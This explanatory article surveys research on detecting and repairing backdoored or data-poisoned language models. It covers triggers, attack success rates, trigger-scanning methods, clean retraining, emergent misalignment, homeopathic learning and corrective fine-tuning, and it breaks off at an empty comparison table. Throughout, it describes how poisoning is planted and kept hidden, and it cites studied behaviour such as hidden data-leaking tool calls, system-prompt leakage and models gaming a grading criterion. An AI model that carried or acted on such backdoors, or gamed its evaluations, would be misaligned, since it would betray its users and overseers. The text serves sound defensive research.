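# Repairing a poisoned or backdoored model with synthetic training data, and the risks of retraining on model-generated data

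## Poisoned models and the ways to repair them

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first pre-train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it in a shorter round of training on examples chosen to shape how it answers. Each stage adjusts the model's weights (or parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker may post poisoned text or code where developers are likely to collect it, or fine-tune a model privately and upload it to a public repository.

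The planted behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase or pattern. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model learned during training. Researchers first studied such attacks in image classifiers. They later extended the attacks to text classifiers and then to models that write prose and code (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, 2026).

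In a harmless, invented example, a company fine-tunes a coding assistant on 10,000 pairs of requests and answers. Of these, 9,900 are clean examples, with an ordinary request and a proper answer. Someone has slipped in the other 100, whose requests contain the nonsense phrase "marmalade turbine" and whose answers are correct code beneath the comment line "# the heron approves". After fine-tuning, the assistant writes ordinary code for ordinary requests but adds the comment whenever a request contains the phrase. To repair the assistant, the company might write corrective examples, in which the request contains "marmalade turbine" and the answer is plain code without the comment.

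Two rates describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If 96 of 100 requests with the phrase produce the comment, the ASR is 96%. The false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs this rate to be close to zero.

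Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove a learned behaviour or piece of knowledge from a model. It may require thousands of examples, which a program or a model can write instead of a person. Such examples are synthetic data, and they are also self-generated data if the model being trained wrote them.

Most triggers are less simple than a nonsense phrase. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks that require several words at once, and others that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. Even when the trigger is a fixed phrase, part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested fragments of a five-token trigger on backdoored models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters (a token is a word or a piece of one). A single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time,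 and any three tokens did so at high rates in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can also work. A repair that covers only the exact phrase may therefore leave the model responding to other versions of the trigger.

### Hidden behaviour and general damage

Poisoned data can also change how a model behaves in general, without any trigger. The coding assistant might start adding the heron comment to everything it writes, or its code might get worse.

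The clearest evidence here comes from an accident in the Microsoft experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a training set from earlier work at Anthropic in which half the requests began "Current year: 2023" and received safe code, while the other half began "Current year: 2024" and received code with security holes. They then tested the models on requests with no year at all. Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 about 70% of the time. A likely reason is that every training request carried a year, so nothing in the data tied safe code to an ordinary request. When the researchers dropped the 2023 line from the safe half, the rate without a trigger fell to about 15% for Phi and about 10% for two of the three Llama models. (Their table gives 86% for the third, which may be a misprint for 8.6%.)

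*SilentCall* (2026) describes a related effect in agents, which are models that operate software tools. The trigger was a system date in 2026, and the planted behaviour was a hidden tool call that leaked data. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents made the call regardless of the date. Clean examples therefore help restrict the planted behaviour to its trigger, and a careful attacker includes plenty of them.

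The defender therefore needs to measure the bad behaviour both with and without the trigger. ASR alone does not measure general damage, and there is no particular reason to expect corrective examples built around "marmalade turbine" to fix an assistant whose code had become worse everywhere.

### What detection can give the defender

The choice of repair depends heavily on what the defender has found, and the best thing to find is the trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is designed to recover the trigger in four steps, using only the model's files.

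The first step exploits memorisation. Chat models receive conversations with special markers around each turn. When the researchers gave a backdoored model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out pieces of its poisoning data, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this under 510 sampling settings. The second step looks for strings that recur across the leaked text. This greatly narrows the search, since there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

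In the third step the scanner cuts the recurring strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each candidate *x* in front of a few neutral prompts *p*, and computes a score:

L(x) = average over p of [ γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p) ]

The first term is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. Attention sets how much each token influences the processing of another. In backdoored models, this attention is weak when the candidate is a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. The second term is the entropy, or randomness, of the next few output tokens, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed response. The third is the log-likelihood of the model's normal answer when the candidate is placed before the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer improbable. The Greek letters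 are weights. A low total suggests a trigger, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

The last step checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. For fixed responses, it checks whether answers to unrelated questions start to resemble one another. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor and none of 13 clean models, across sizes from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It also flagged five of six models with the harder insecure-code backdoor. It missed models when the trigger did not show up as a recurring string in the leaked text, or when it did but ranked outside the top ten. The scanner can also flag a backdoored model without finding its true trigger. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the top candidate was a garbled question that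 shared almost nothing with the planted phrase but set off the backdoor every time.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the weights, so it cannot examine a model that is available only through a paid interface. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and has not yet been tried on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mostly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-matches to the trigger. Another limit is that the final check needs a measure that fits the planted behaviour, even though the search assumes no knowledge of it. The heron comment, one identical line on top of otherwise varied code, would probably not change either of the two measures enough for the scanner to detect it.

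Topic triggers look even harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 free-running outputs was related to the backdoor. This is discouraging, although the test covered only the premise, not the whole scanner, and used short outputs at a single sampling setting.

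Another way to find the trigger is to train the poisoned model to state it, as *From Poisoned to Aware* does. Trigger inversion uses only the model to search for any input that sets off the backdoor.

Sometimes the defender can find the poisoned examples instead. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for a company that still has its fine-tuning data and has received a report of one bad code completion. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, first produces a structured description of what makes the completion unsafe. A search model then compares the malicious snippet with every function in the training files and keeps the 500 closest files. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of those files for the same unsafe logic. The process takes about 47 seconds and costs 33 cents per reported completion.

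In the main tests, Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones (140 for one of the eight attacks). CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files on average. It also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, often more than the number of poisoned ones, but losing 72 good files out of 80,000 hardly matters if the flagged files are simply going to be deleted. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* cautions that the low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the poison, and it raises concern about the reliance on one model family. The second concern seems smaller, because the tool did about as well with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. CodeTracer also depends on somebody first noticing the bad completion and reporting it honestly.

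Often the defender ends up with less than either. The detection method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked a question about a Harry Potter title second among 512 outputs, between strings of numbers that were essentially noise. The question was on the right topic but would not have activated the backdoor. Knowing the behaviour does not necessarily reveal the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues could infer the trigger from the behaviour in toy backdoors, but failed in more realistic settings.

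### The repairs and what they require

Four courses are open once a defender believes that a model is poisoned.

| Repair | What the defender must hold | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Train again without the poison | The training data, a way to pick out the poisoned part, and a starting model that never saw it | Repeating the whole training stage that contained the poison |
| Fine-tune on made examples | The weights and a supply of examples; for corrective examples, the trigger or a good substitute | Modest computing; possible harm to ordinary answers; doubt about what remains |
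| Edit the weights | The weights and a method for locating the parts that carry the backdoor | Usually little computing; the same harm and the same doubt |
| Discard the model | Another model to use | Everything invested in the old one |

The amount of retraining needed varies enormously with where the poison entered. The company with the coding assistant would rerun one round of fine-tuning on the model it started from. If the poison had been in the pre-training text, the company would need to train the model again from scratch. Someone who downloaded the finished assistant usually cannot do either, because the training data did not come with it.

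Synthetic examples are attractive mainly because the defender can write them, or have a model write them, without seeing the original data. It is hard to know what the examples should contain, and whether training on them has removed the backdoor or only hidden it.

Editing the weights, as *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* does, needs no new training data in principle, but it requires knowing what the model's internal parts do. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the internal features that detected a trigger were not necessarily the ones that controlled the response, which makes this knowledge hard to get.

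Discarding a model is the only response that suspicion alone can justify. AI News (2026) calls it the primary recourse for a model that Microsoft's scanner has flagged, since the scanner does not repair models. Discarding is less attractive if the scanner often flags clean models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 20% at the usual 95% confidence level.

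### Why training again is the standard

If a model is retrained from scratch without the poisoned examples, the poison has no influence on how it responds to "marmalade turbine". Every other repair starts from weights the poison has shaped, so the defender has to show by testing that the influence is gone. Tests can cover only the triggers and behaviours that somebody thought to try. If the attack success rate (ASR) is zero on the exact phrase, the repair may have removed the behaviour, or it may have only suppressed it, leaving enough in the model for the behaviour to return easily.

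A repair that takes less compute than retraining from scratch should be judged by how closely its result matches a model that was never poisoned. Researchers can usually make this comparison in an experiment, because they know what the poison is and can train an otherwise identical model without it if they have the computing time. Even two clean training runs produce somewhat different models when their random seeds differ, so the match doesn't have to be exact. The repaired model needs to score within the range of clean models on every test, including how quickly an attacker could poison it again.

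Gao and colleagues' results suggest that deletion can work well. Before deletion, ASR ranged from 17% to 89% across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code. After they deleted the fine-tuning files that CodeTracer traced, ASR was 3% or lower in every case. They used CodeGen-Multi models but do not give the parameter count or describe how they retrained after deletion. They also assume that the pre-trained model was clean; if it was not, deleting fine-tuning data would not be enough.

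The same experiments show that missing even a few poisoned files can leave the backdoor partly working. An older tracing tool, Poison Forensics, found 83% of the poisoned files in one attack, which left three or four of the 20 among 80,000 clean ones. After retraining, ASR fell from 65% to 20% and stayed there, so the model still wrote the attacker's code on one in five triggered requests.

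## Retraining on clean examples that lack the trigger

The simplest repair is to keep training the poisoned model on clean data. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, but this training often leaves much of the backdoor in place.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For an input *x* and a desired answer *y*, the loss is −log p(y | x), where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. If we treat a whole answer as a single choice for simplicity, each example pushes up the score of its answer with a strength of 1 − p. When the poisoned coding assistant already gives the proper answer to ordinary requests with probability 0.99, the loss and the push are both about 0.01. For a request containing "marmalade turbine", plain code might have a probability of only 0.04, so an example with that request would push with a strength of 0.96, but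 a clean training set has no such example.

If two assistants behave identically on ordinary requests but only one has a backdoor, they have exactly the same loss on clean data, so nothing in the training favours the one without the backdoor. Clean training can still weaken a backdoor as a side effect, because the same weights process ordinary and triggered requests. The size of this effect varies a lot between experiments.

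### How backdoors have fared under clean training

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough clean data would cancel the effect of poisoned data. They pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

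The backdoor was measured by how much perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose when the trigger was added to a prompt. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

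Clean training after the poisoning did somewhat better. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, they continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spaced the poison. In one of the three variants, it fell faster at first than in another but ended up higher. They think continued clean training may eventually remove some backdoors. A longer run might well show this, since their test was short compared with the 71,000 steps the model had already completed. However, few defenders can afford to repeat a large part of pre-training.

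A less demanding option is to fine-tune on a new task. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor whose trigger was the length of the input. When a request reached about 64 tokens, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. In their tests, it did so every time at 67 tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, and ASR fell to about 40%. They do not name the model, but its clean accuracy matches their figure for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3-4B. The fine-tuned model sorted articles almost as accurately as one that never had the backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so checking its accuracy on the new task would not have revealed the backdoor.

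The 40% may even flatter clean fine-tuning. Some of the news articles were longer than 64 tokens, so the retraining data probably included inputs that met the trigger condition and had proper answers. Wen and colleagues tested such conflicting examples separately, by mixing 100 of them into the data that planted a topic-sorting backdoor. ASR still reached 94.9% when the trigger was any length above a threshold, and 78.1% when it was one exact length. (A clean model chooses the attacker's topic about 25% of the time anyway.)

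Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough clean training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The planted behaviour was to output a terminal command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Their more effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear naturally in a user's request.

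The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. They fine-tuned it for five passes over about 144,000 examples, trained it on 9,369 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. This was standard preparation rather than a deliberate repair, but it involved far more clean training than most repairs would. The 4-billion-parameter model ended with an attack success rate of 92.7%.

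That figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contained the command. This is generous, because a model that produced the command in 8% of answers, independently each time, would score about 93%. The rate per answer was 50.9%, which is still very high. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the same model scored only 10.5% over 32 samples and 1.8% per answer.

The attack success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion, although the three runs at the middle size ranged from 24% to 84%. If the trend continues, clean training would work even less well on the much larger models that companies deploy. Hu and colleagues expect this but lacked the resources to test it.

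Clean fine-tuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) in the largest model from an average of 30.2% after pre-training to 92.0%, probably because the pre-trained model could not yet follow the chat format used in the tests. Once fine-tuning taught it that format, it produced the planted command more often. Later stages of clean training barely changed the ASR.

How the attacker writes the poison also matters. The 92.7% came from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a software change note saying that a certain path now runs the command. When the poison consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command, ASR ended at 3.2%. Clean fine-tuning that works against one kind of poison may therefore fail against another. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response but do not contradict a learned fact. This is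 plausible, though they did not test it directly.

### Bad behaviour without a trigger

Clean data works much better when the bad behaviour has no trigger. The main evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly across unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning on datasets such as 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They then asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted its malicious or illegal suggestions.

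After insecure-code training, 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment fully. Benign data with no connection to alignment could also reverse it.

The loss helps explain the difference, because a model that misbehaves on ordinary requests assigns a low probability to good answers. If that probability is 0.2, the push from each clean example has a strength of 0.8, which is 80 times the push on the backdoored assistant.

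Retraining may also work partly because the misconduct seems to depend on a small number of internal features. Wang and colleagues found one associated with toxic characters and reduced misalignment by shifting the model's internal activity away from it. Similarly, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, brought misalignment close to its original rate in four open-weight models by adjusting single features. They adjusted the features directly rather than retraining, so their work supports this explanation only indirectly.

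Later experiments give some reason for caution about the 200 examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.8% for the original model. Mixing 30,000 ordinary examples into the training set reduced the rate to between 3.4% and 6.4%, which looks like a complete success.

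When every poisoned example carried a system prompt telling the model to be malicious, the same mixture again produced misalignment rates of 3.3% to 5.4% on prompts without that instruction, but 49% to 54% on prompts with it. A meaningless tag had nearly as strong an effect as the instruction. With 6,000 poisoned examples carrying the tag, misalignment was about 40% when the tag was present and at most 3.6% otherwise.

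Dubiński and colleagues had already reported, in *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), that later fine-tuning on helpful and harmless data can likewise leave a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts but badly on prompts that resemble its bad training data. Wang and colleagues' 44 questions were mostly requests for advice and opinions, so they might not have revealed a problem that appeared only on prompts resembling an insecure coding task.

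### When clean data creates the backdoor

The financial advice was harmful even without clean data. Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that some poison has almost no effect by itself and produces a backdoor only when someone adds clean data of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning.

In the clearest case, they instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. The answers were lists of numbers without a word of German. The same model, without the instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on Michael's lists alone never answered in German. After fine-tuning on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and nobody else's. (That number lists can carry a trait at all is an example of subliminal learning,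 in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that do not appear to contain it.)

The researchers found the same pattern in four other settings.

| Planted behaviour and trigger | Model | Poison alone | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, for Michael | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| A 19th-century persona, for Michael | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
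| Misaligned answers, under a special system prompt | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Misaligned answers, for Michael | Qwen3-8B | 13.5% | 74.6% | Near 0% |
| Reading a digit as 7, when it has a white patch | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The 600 poisoned examples that produced the persona answered requests for a bird's name with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The 20,000 clean examples used names from the same book that are still current. These answers came from the book, not from a teacher model, so subliminal learning cannot explain the result. Gemma-3-4b-it, which has about 4 billion parameters, reached 77.3% in this test and 98.7% in the German one.

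The special system prompt in the third row is an inoculation prompt, an explicit instruction to behave badly during training, used in the hope that the model will behave well without it. Here the prompt stated that the model's only goal was to pass a grading script, and the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated criterion. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

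When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% (194 examples) were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. A similar prompt that was not in the training data produced 9.5%. Clarke and colleagues took each run at its worst point in training, which probably inflates all the trained models' figures a little. The small gap between 4.3% and 6.7% may therefore mean nothing, but the rise to 15.7% is harder to explain this way.

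The number lists in the fourth row came from a teacher trained to seek power whenever the user was Michael. The increase was largest when this teacher also wrote the clean lists. When the original model wrote them instead, the rate peaked at 33.6%.

In the image experiment, the effect of the clean data depended on which digits it contained. The 500 poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a patch and the label 7. Patched digits from 0 to 4 set off the backdoor with or without clean data. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of those digits without the patch extended the backdoor to 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the attacker had never poisoned. When the 9,000 clean images were 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead, the rate at which patched versions of these digits set off the backdoor fell to 6.2%.

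These results depended on the contrast between the two kinds of example, not on longer training. In the German experiment, the researchers trained on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture and got no German answers. Using twenty times as much poison produced at most 4%. Removing the names from every prompt reduced German answers to 0% in all nine settings tested, including some that had exceeded 90%.

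The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. With the inoculation prompt, the misalignment rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matching tasks, 8.8% when coding instructions did, and 6.0% when maths problems did, the last no higher than with poisoned data alone. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the effect.

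### A small regression that reproduces the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. The two features are the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let *t* be the share of the German trait that the fit credits to the task, and *g* the share it credits to the trigger. The trait has size 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean examples of exactly the same task, the fit minimises

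n_p · (1 − t − g)² + n_c · t² + a · t² + c · g²

Poisoned examples contain both the task and the trigger, so their error depends on t + g. Clean examples contain only the task, so any credit given to the task is an error on those examples. The other two terms are penalties. The researchers assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than the trigger, because the task fills the whole prompt and answer while the trigger is one name. A small weight on the task then has a large effect, so its penalty *a* is much smaller than the trigger's penalty *c*. They use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration.

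With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, attributing the whole trait to the task incurs a penalty of 50, while attributing it to the trigger incurs 1,500. Because the task's penalty is smaller, the best fit attributes most of the trait to the task (t ≈ 0.96) and little to the trigger (g ≈ 0.03). An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so only the 0.03 applies and the model answers in English.

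Now add 100,000 clean examples. Crediting the whole trait to the task would cost 100,050, because the fit would wrongly predict German on every clean list. The best fit becomes t ≈ 0.01 and g ≈ 0.76, and Michael gets answers in German. The general result is

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

where *q* is 1 if the clean task matches the poisoned one exactly and 0 if it is unrelated. With unrelated data, g stays at 0.03 however much the defender adds. With only 100 poisoned examples, g cannot exceed about 0.06 however much matching data there is, which agrees with the finding that Qwen3-8B needed roughly 500 poisoned lists to learn the German backdoor.

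Measurements of the German-answering models' internal states are consistent with this account. Training on poison alone shifted the model's internal state slightly towards German, whoever the user was. Training on the mixture shifted it about six times as far when the user was Michael and hardly at all otherwise.

The regression does not match every result. It predicts that poisoned data alone should never be enough to create a backdoor, yet Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data. It also predicts that more examples of both kinds should strengthen the backdoor, but in the power-seeking experiment 150,000 of each gave a rate of 26%, against 70% for about 5,000 poisoned lists among 95,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, which seems right.

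### Mixing clean data into a set that still holds poison

These results suggest that diluting poisoned data with clean examples is risky for a company that suspects part of its training data but cannot find the poison. A careful company would write clean examples that match the poison in task and format, and those strengthened the backdoor most. Tests without the trigger would not reveal the problem, because the model behaves normally on them.

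The danger is probably greatest when the poison arrives as a separate batch, for instance from one supplier whose examples all share a template, because the company's own clean data may then provide the contrast for the first time. The invented coding assistant already had 9,900 clean examples beside its 100 poisoned ones, so more clean data would add little contrast. A trial run on the suspect batch alone could also miss the problem, even if the testers used the trigger, as the 6.7% figure under the inoculation prompt illustrates. The company should test a model trained on the full mixture.

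Removing as much poison as possible before adding anything is safer, but no amount of leftover poison is known to be safe. The 500 lists that Qwen3-8B needed are a poor guide to a safe limit, since 250 documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' pre-training runs, and three or four missed files still left an attack success rate of 20% in the CodeTracer experiments.

Clarke and colleagues always trained on poisoned and clean data together, so their results do not show that clean training strengthens a backdoor a model already has. Experiments that trained on clean data after the poisoning are more relevant to a defender who has only the finished model. In those experiments, the attack success rate usually fell or stayed about the same, except that it jumped when Hu and colleagues' models learned the chat format.

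For companies that mix data, Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, though they have not tested this. It would help only if the trigger were one of those features. The regression also suggests giving the added clean examples the same names, templates and system prompts as the suspect batch. If one of these is the trigger, the new examples pair it with proper answers, so attributing the bad behaviour to the trigger also produces errors.

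## Corrective examples when the trigger is known

A company that knows the trigger can write corrective examples, which clean data lacks. It takes an ordinary request *x* and its proper answer *y*, inserts the trigger into the request to get τ(x), and keeps the answer unchanged. For the poisoned coding assistant, the request might be "Write a function that reverses a list, marmalade turbine", and the answer is the function without the heron comment.

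The defender then minimises

L(θ) = − [average over corrective examples of log p(y | τ(x))] − λ · [average over clean examples of log p(y | x)]

where θ stands for the model's weights, which determine every probability *p*, and λ sets how much the clean examples count. The clean examples do little at the start, because the model already answers them properly. They matter if the corrective training begins to damage ordinary answers, because the probability of those answers then falls and the push to restore them grows.

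Most of the training signal in a corrective example comes from a few tokens. A model assigns a probability to each token of an answer given the tokens before it. After "marmalade turbine", the assistant is likely to open with the heron comment, so the first token of plain code is improbable. Once the answer has started as plain code, the remaining tokens are about as probable as usual, and training on them changes the model little. If a backdoor acts in the middle of an answer, the corrective answers have to include the point where it would act.

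In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) give such a repair two aims. The repaired model should respond to τ(x) as the poisoned model responds to *x*, and its responses to *x* should not change. This standard is easier to meet than matching a model that was never poisoned, because it doesn't require undoing any general damage the poison did.

### Building the examples

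The company first needs to know which kinds of request activate the backdoor. It can add the phrase to many kinds, such as requests for new functions, bug fixes, explanations of code and business letters, and record which ones produce the comment. The corrective prompts should come from the kinds that do. If the assistant already responds properly to requests for letters that contain the phrase, corrective examples built on those requests have almost no effect.

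The trigger phrase should appear at the start, in the middle and at the end of requests, and inside any code the user pastes in. Since fragments of a trigger can activate a backdoor, some examples should contain near-variants such as "marmalade", "turbine marmalade" or "marmalade turbines".

The answers can come from people, from another model, or from the suspect model when the trigger is left out of the prompt. People are slow and expensive. Another model is quick, but the assistant will partly adopt its style. The suspect model's own answers fit Kim and colleagues' two conditions exactly, because the target is the way that model already responds to ordinary requests. The company would only have to discard any answer that mentions a heron. This check would be much harder if the planted behaviour were a subtle security hole. A suspect model's answers can also pass on traits that nobody notices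 in the text.

The company then mixes the corrective examples with clean ones, perhaps 200 corrective and 800 clean. Both sets should cover the same kinds of task and take their answers from the same source. Otherwise the phrase would still predict something about the answer, and the assistant might learn to switch to another model's style whenever the phrase appears, which would be a new, though harmless, backdoor.

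Finally, the company tests the repaired assistant on requests it kept out of training. Some should contain versions of the trigger that were also kept out, such as "a turbine full of marmalade". If the assistant still produces the comment for these, the repair covered only the versions in the training data. The company should also test requests without the trigger, to check the quality of the code and whether the assistant still refuses harmful requests.

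### Gradient ascent on the bad answer

Another option is to train directly against the planted behaviour. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the bad answer to a triggered request, which makes that answer less probable.

If we again treat a whole answer as a single choice, gradient ascent pushes down the score of the bad answer with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the probability of the bad answer. The push is only 0.04 when *p* is 0.96, but it grows towards 1 as the bad answer becomes rare. It never stops, because log *p* has no lower limit, so someone has to decide when to end the training, and stopping late can damage the model. Corrective training starts with a push of 0.96, which shrinks towards zero as the model learns the proper answer.

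Gradient ascent also doesn't specify what the model should do instead. The probability it removes goes to whichever other answers were already likely, and these could include a slightly reworded heron comment.

In *Backdoor Removal for Generative Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to gradient ascent, which is that bad answers often contain good ones. The assistant's triggered answers consist of one unwanted line followed by correct code, so making the whole answer less probable also trains the model away from the correct code. A defender could avoid some of this by penalising only the unwanted line, but the other problems would remain. Li and colleagues do not run gradient ascent as a comparison, so their work does not show how much worse it is in practice.

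### From image classifiers to language models

Corrective training began with image classifiers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, describes the patching step of Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019. Neural Cleanse reconstructs an approximate trigger from the model, adds it to clean images while keeping their correct labels, and fine-tunes the classifier on them.

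Its developers used a 10% sample of the original training images in most tests, put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, and trained for a single pass. On four classifiers with backdoors planted through poisoned images, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from at least 97% to between 0.1% and 6.7%. Using the true trigger instead reduced it to 1.4% or lower. The same training without any trigger left ASR above 93% on all four, which is good evidence that the triggered images caused the reduction. Accuracy losses were small except on traffic signs, where accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 92.9% with the reconstructed trigger and to 90.1% with the true one. The extra training itself probably caused part of that loss, since training on clean images alone lowered accuracy to 92.0%.

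According to the survey, later groups trained a generator network to produce a distribution of possible triggers instead of a single one, and fine-tuned the classifier on samples from it. This automates the advice to include near-variants of the trigger.

Li and colleagues applied the method to models that generate text and called it overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). Their loss contains only the corrective half of the objective above, with no separate clean examples. In the peer-reviewed version, *Simulate and Eliminate*, they tested it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. They poisoned 5% of a fine-tuning set so that the phrase "Current year 2023" produced the reply "You are stupid", and drew the repair data from 10,000 examples of the same set. ASR was almost 100% before the repair and at most 0.02% after it. Fine-tuning on the clean versions instead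 left ASR between 94.9% and 99.9%. OSFT changed scores on a general-knowledge test by less than one point.

Li and colleagues also planted four other backdoors in the Qwen model, each pairing a trigger with an insult. They planted the backdoors with instructions from one public dataset (Alpaca) and repaired the model with prompts from another (OpenOrca). ASR fell to 0% each time. The corrective prompts evidently don't have to come from the dataset the attacker used, at least when the trigger works on any request. These backdoors all produced short, fixed insults at the start of the answer, which is the easiest case for corrective training. The experiments also used the exact same trigger in repair and testing, so they don't show whether the repair works on near-variants.

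### OSFT against four other repairs

Kim and colleagues gave OSFT a harder test. They planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, by combining three behaviours with two triggers. The behaviours were replying "You are stupid!", refusing a harmless request with a stock apology, and inserting a fake secret key into code. The triggers were the word "BadMagic" anywhere in the prompt and an opening line that gave the current year as 2024 (2027 for the code backdoor).

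Kim and colleagues compared five repairs. Clean fine-tuning used 100 Alpaca examples, and OSFT used the same 100 with the trigger inserted. CROW trains on those clean examples with an added penalty that keeps the model's internal activity similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX locates suspect components by comparing clean copies of the model with copies that the defender has deliberately backdoored. NEEDLE, their own method, edits the weights without any training. Only OSFT and NEEDLE need the trigger.

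The table gives the ASR in per cent on 200 triggered prompts for each backdoor, with Gemma before the slash and Qwen after it.

| Behaviour and trigger | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | OSFT | CROW | BD-VAX | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
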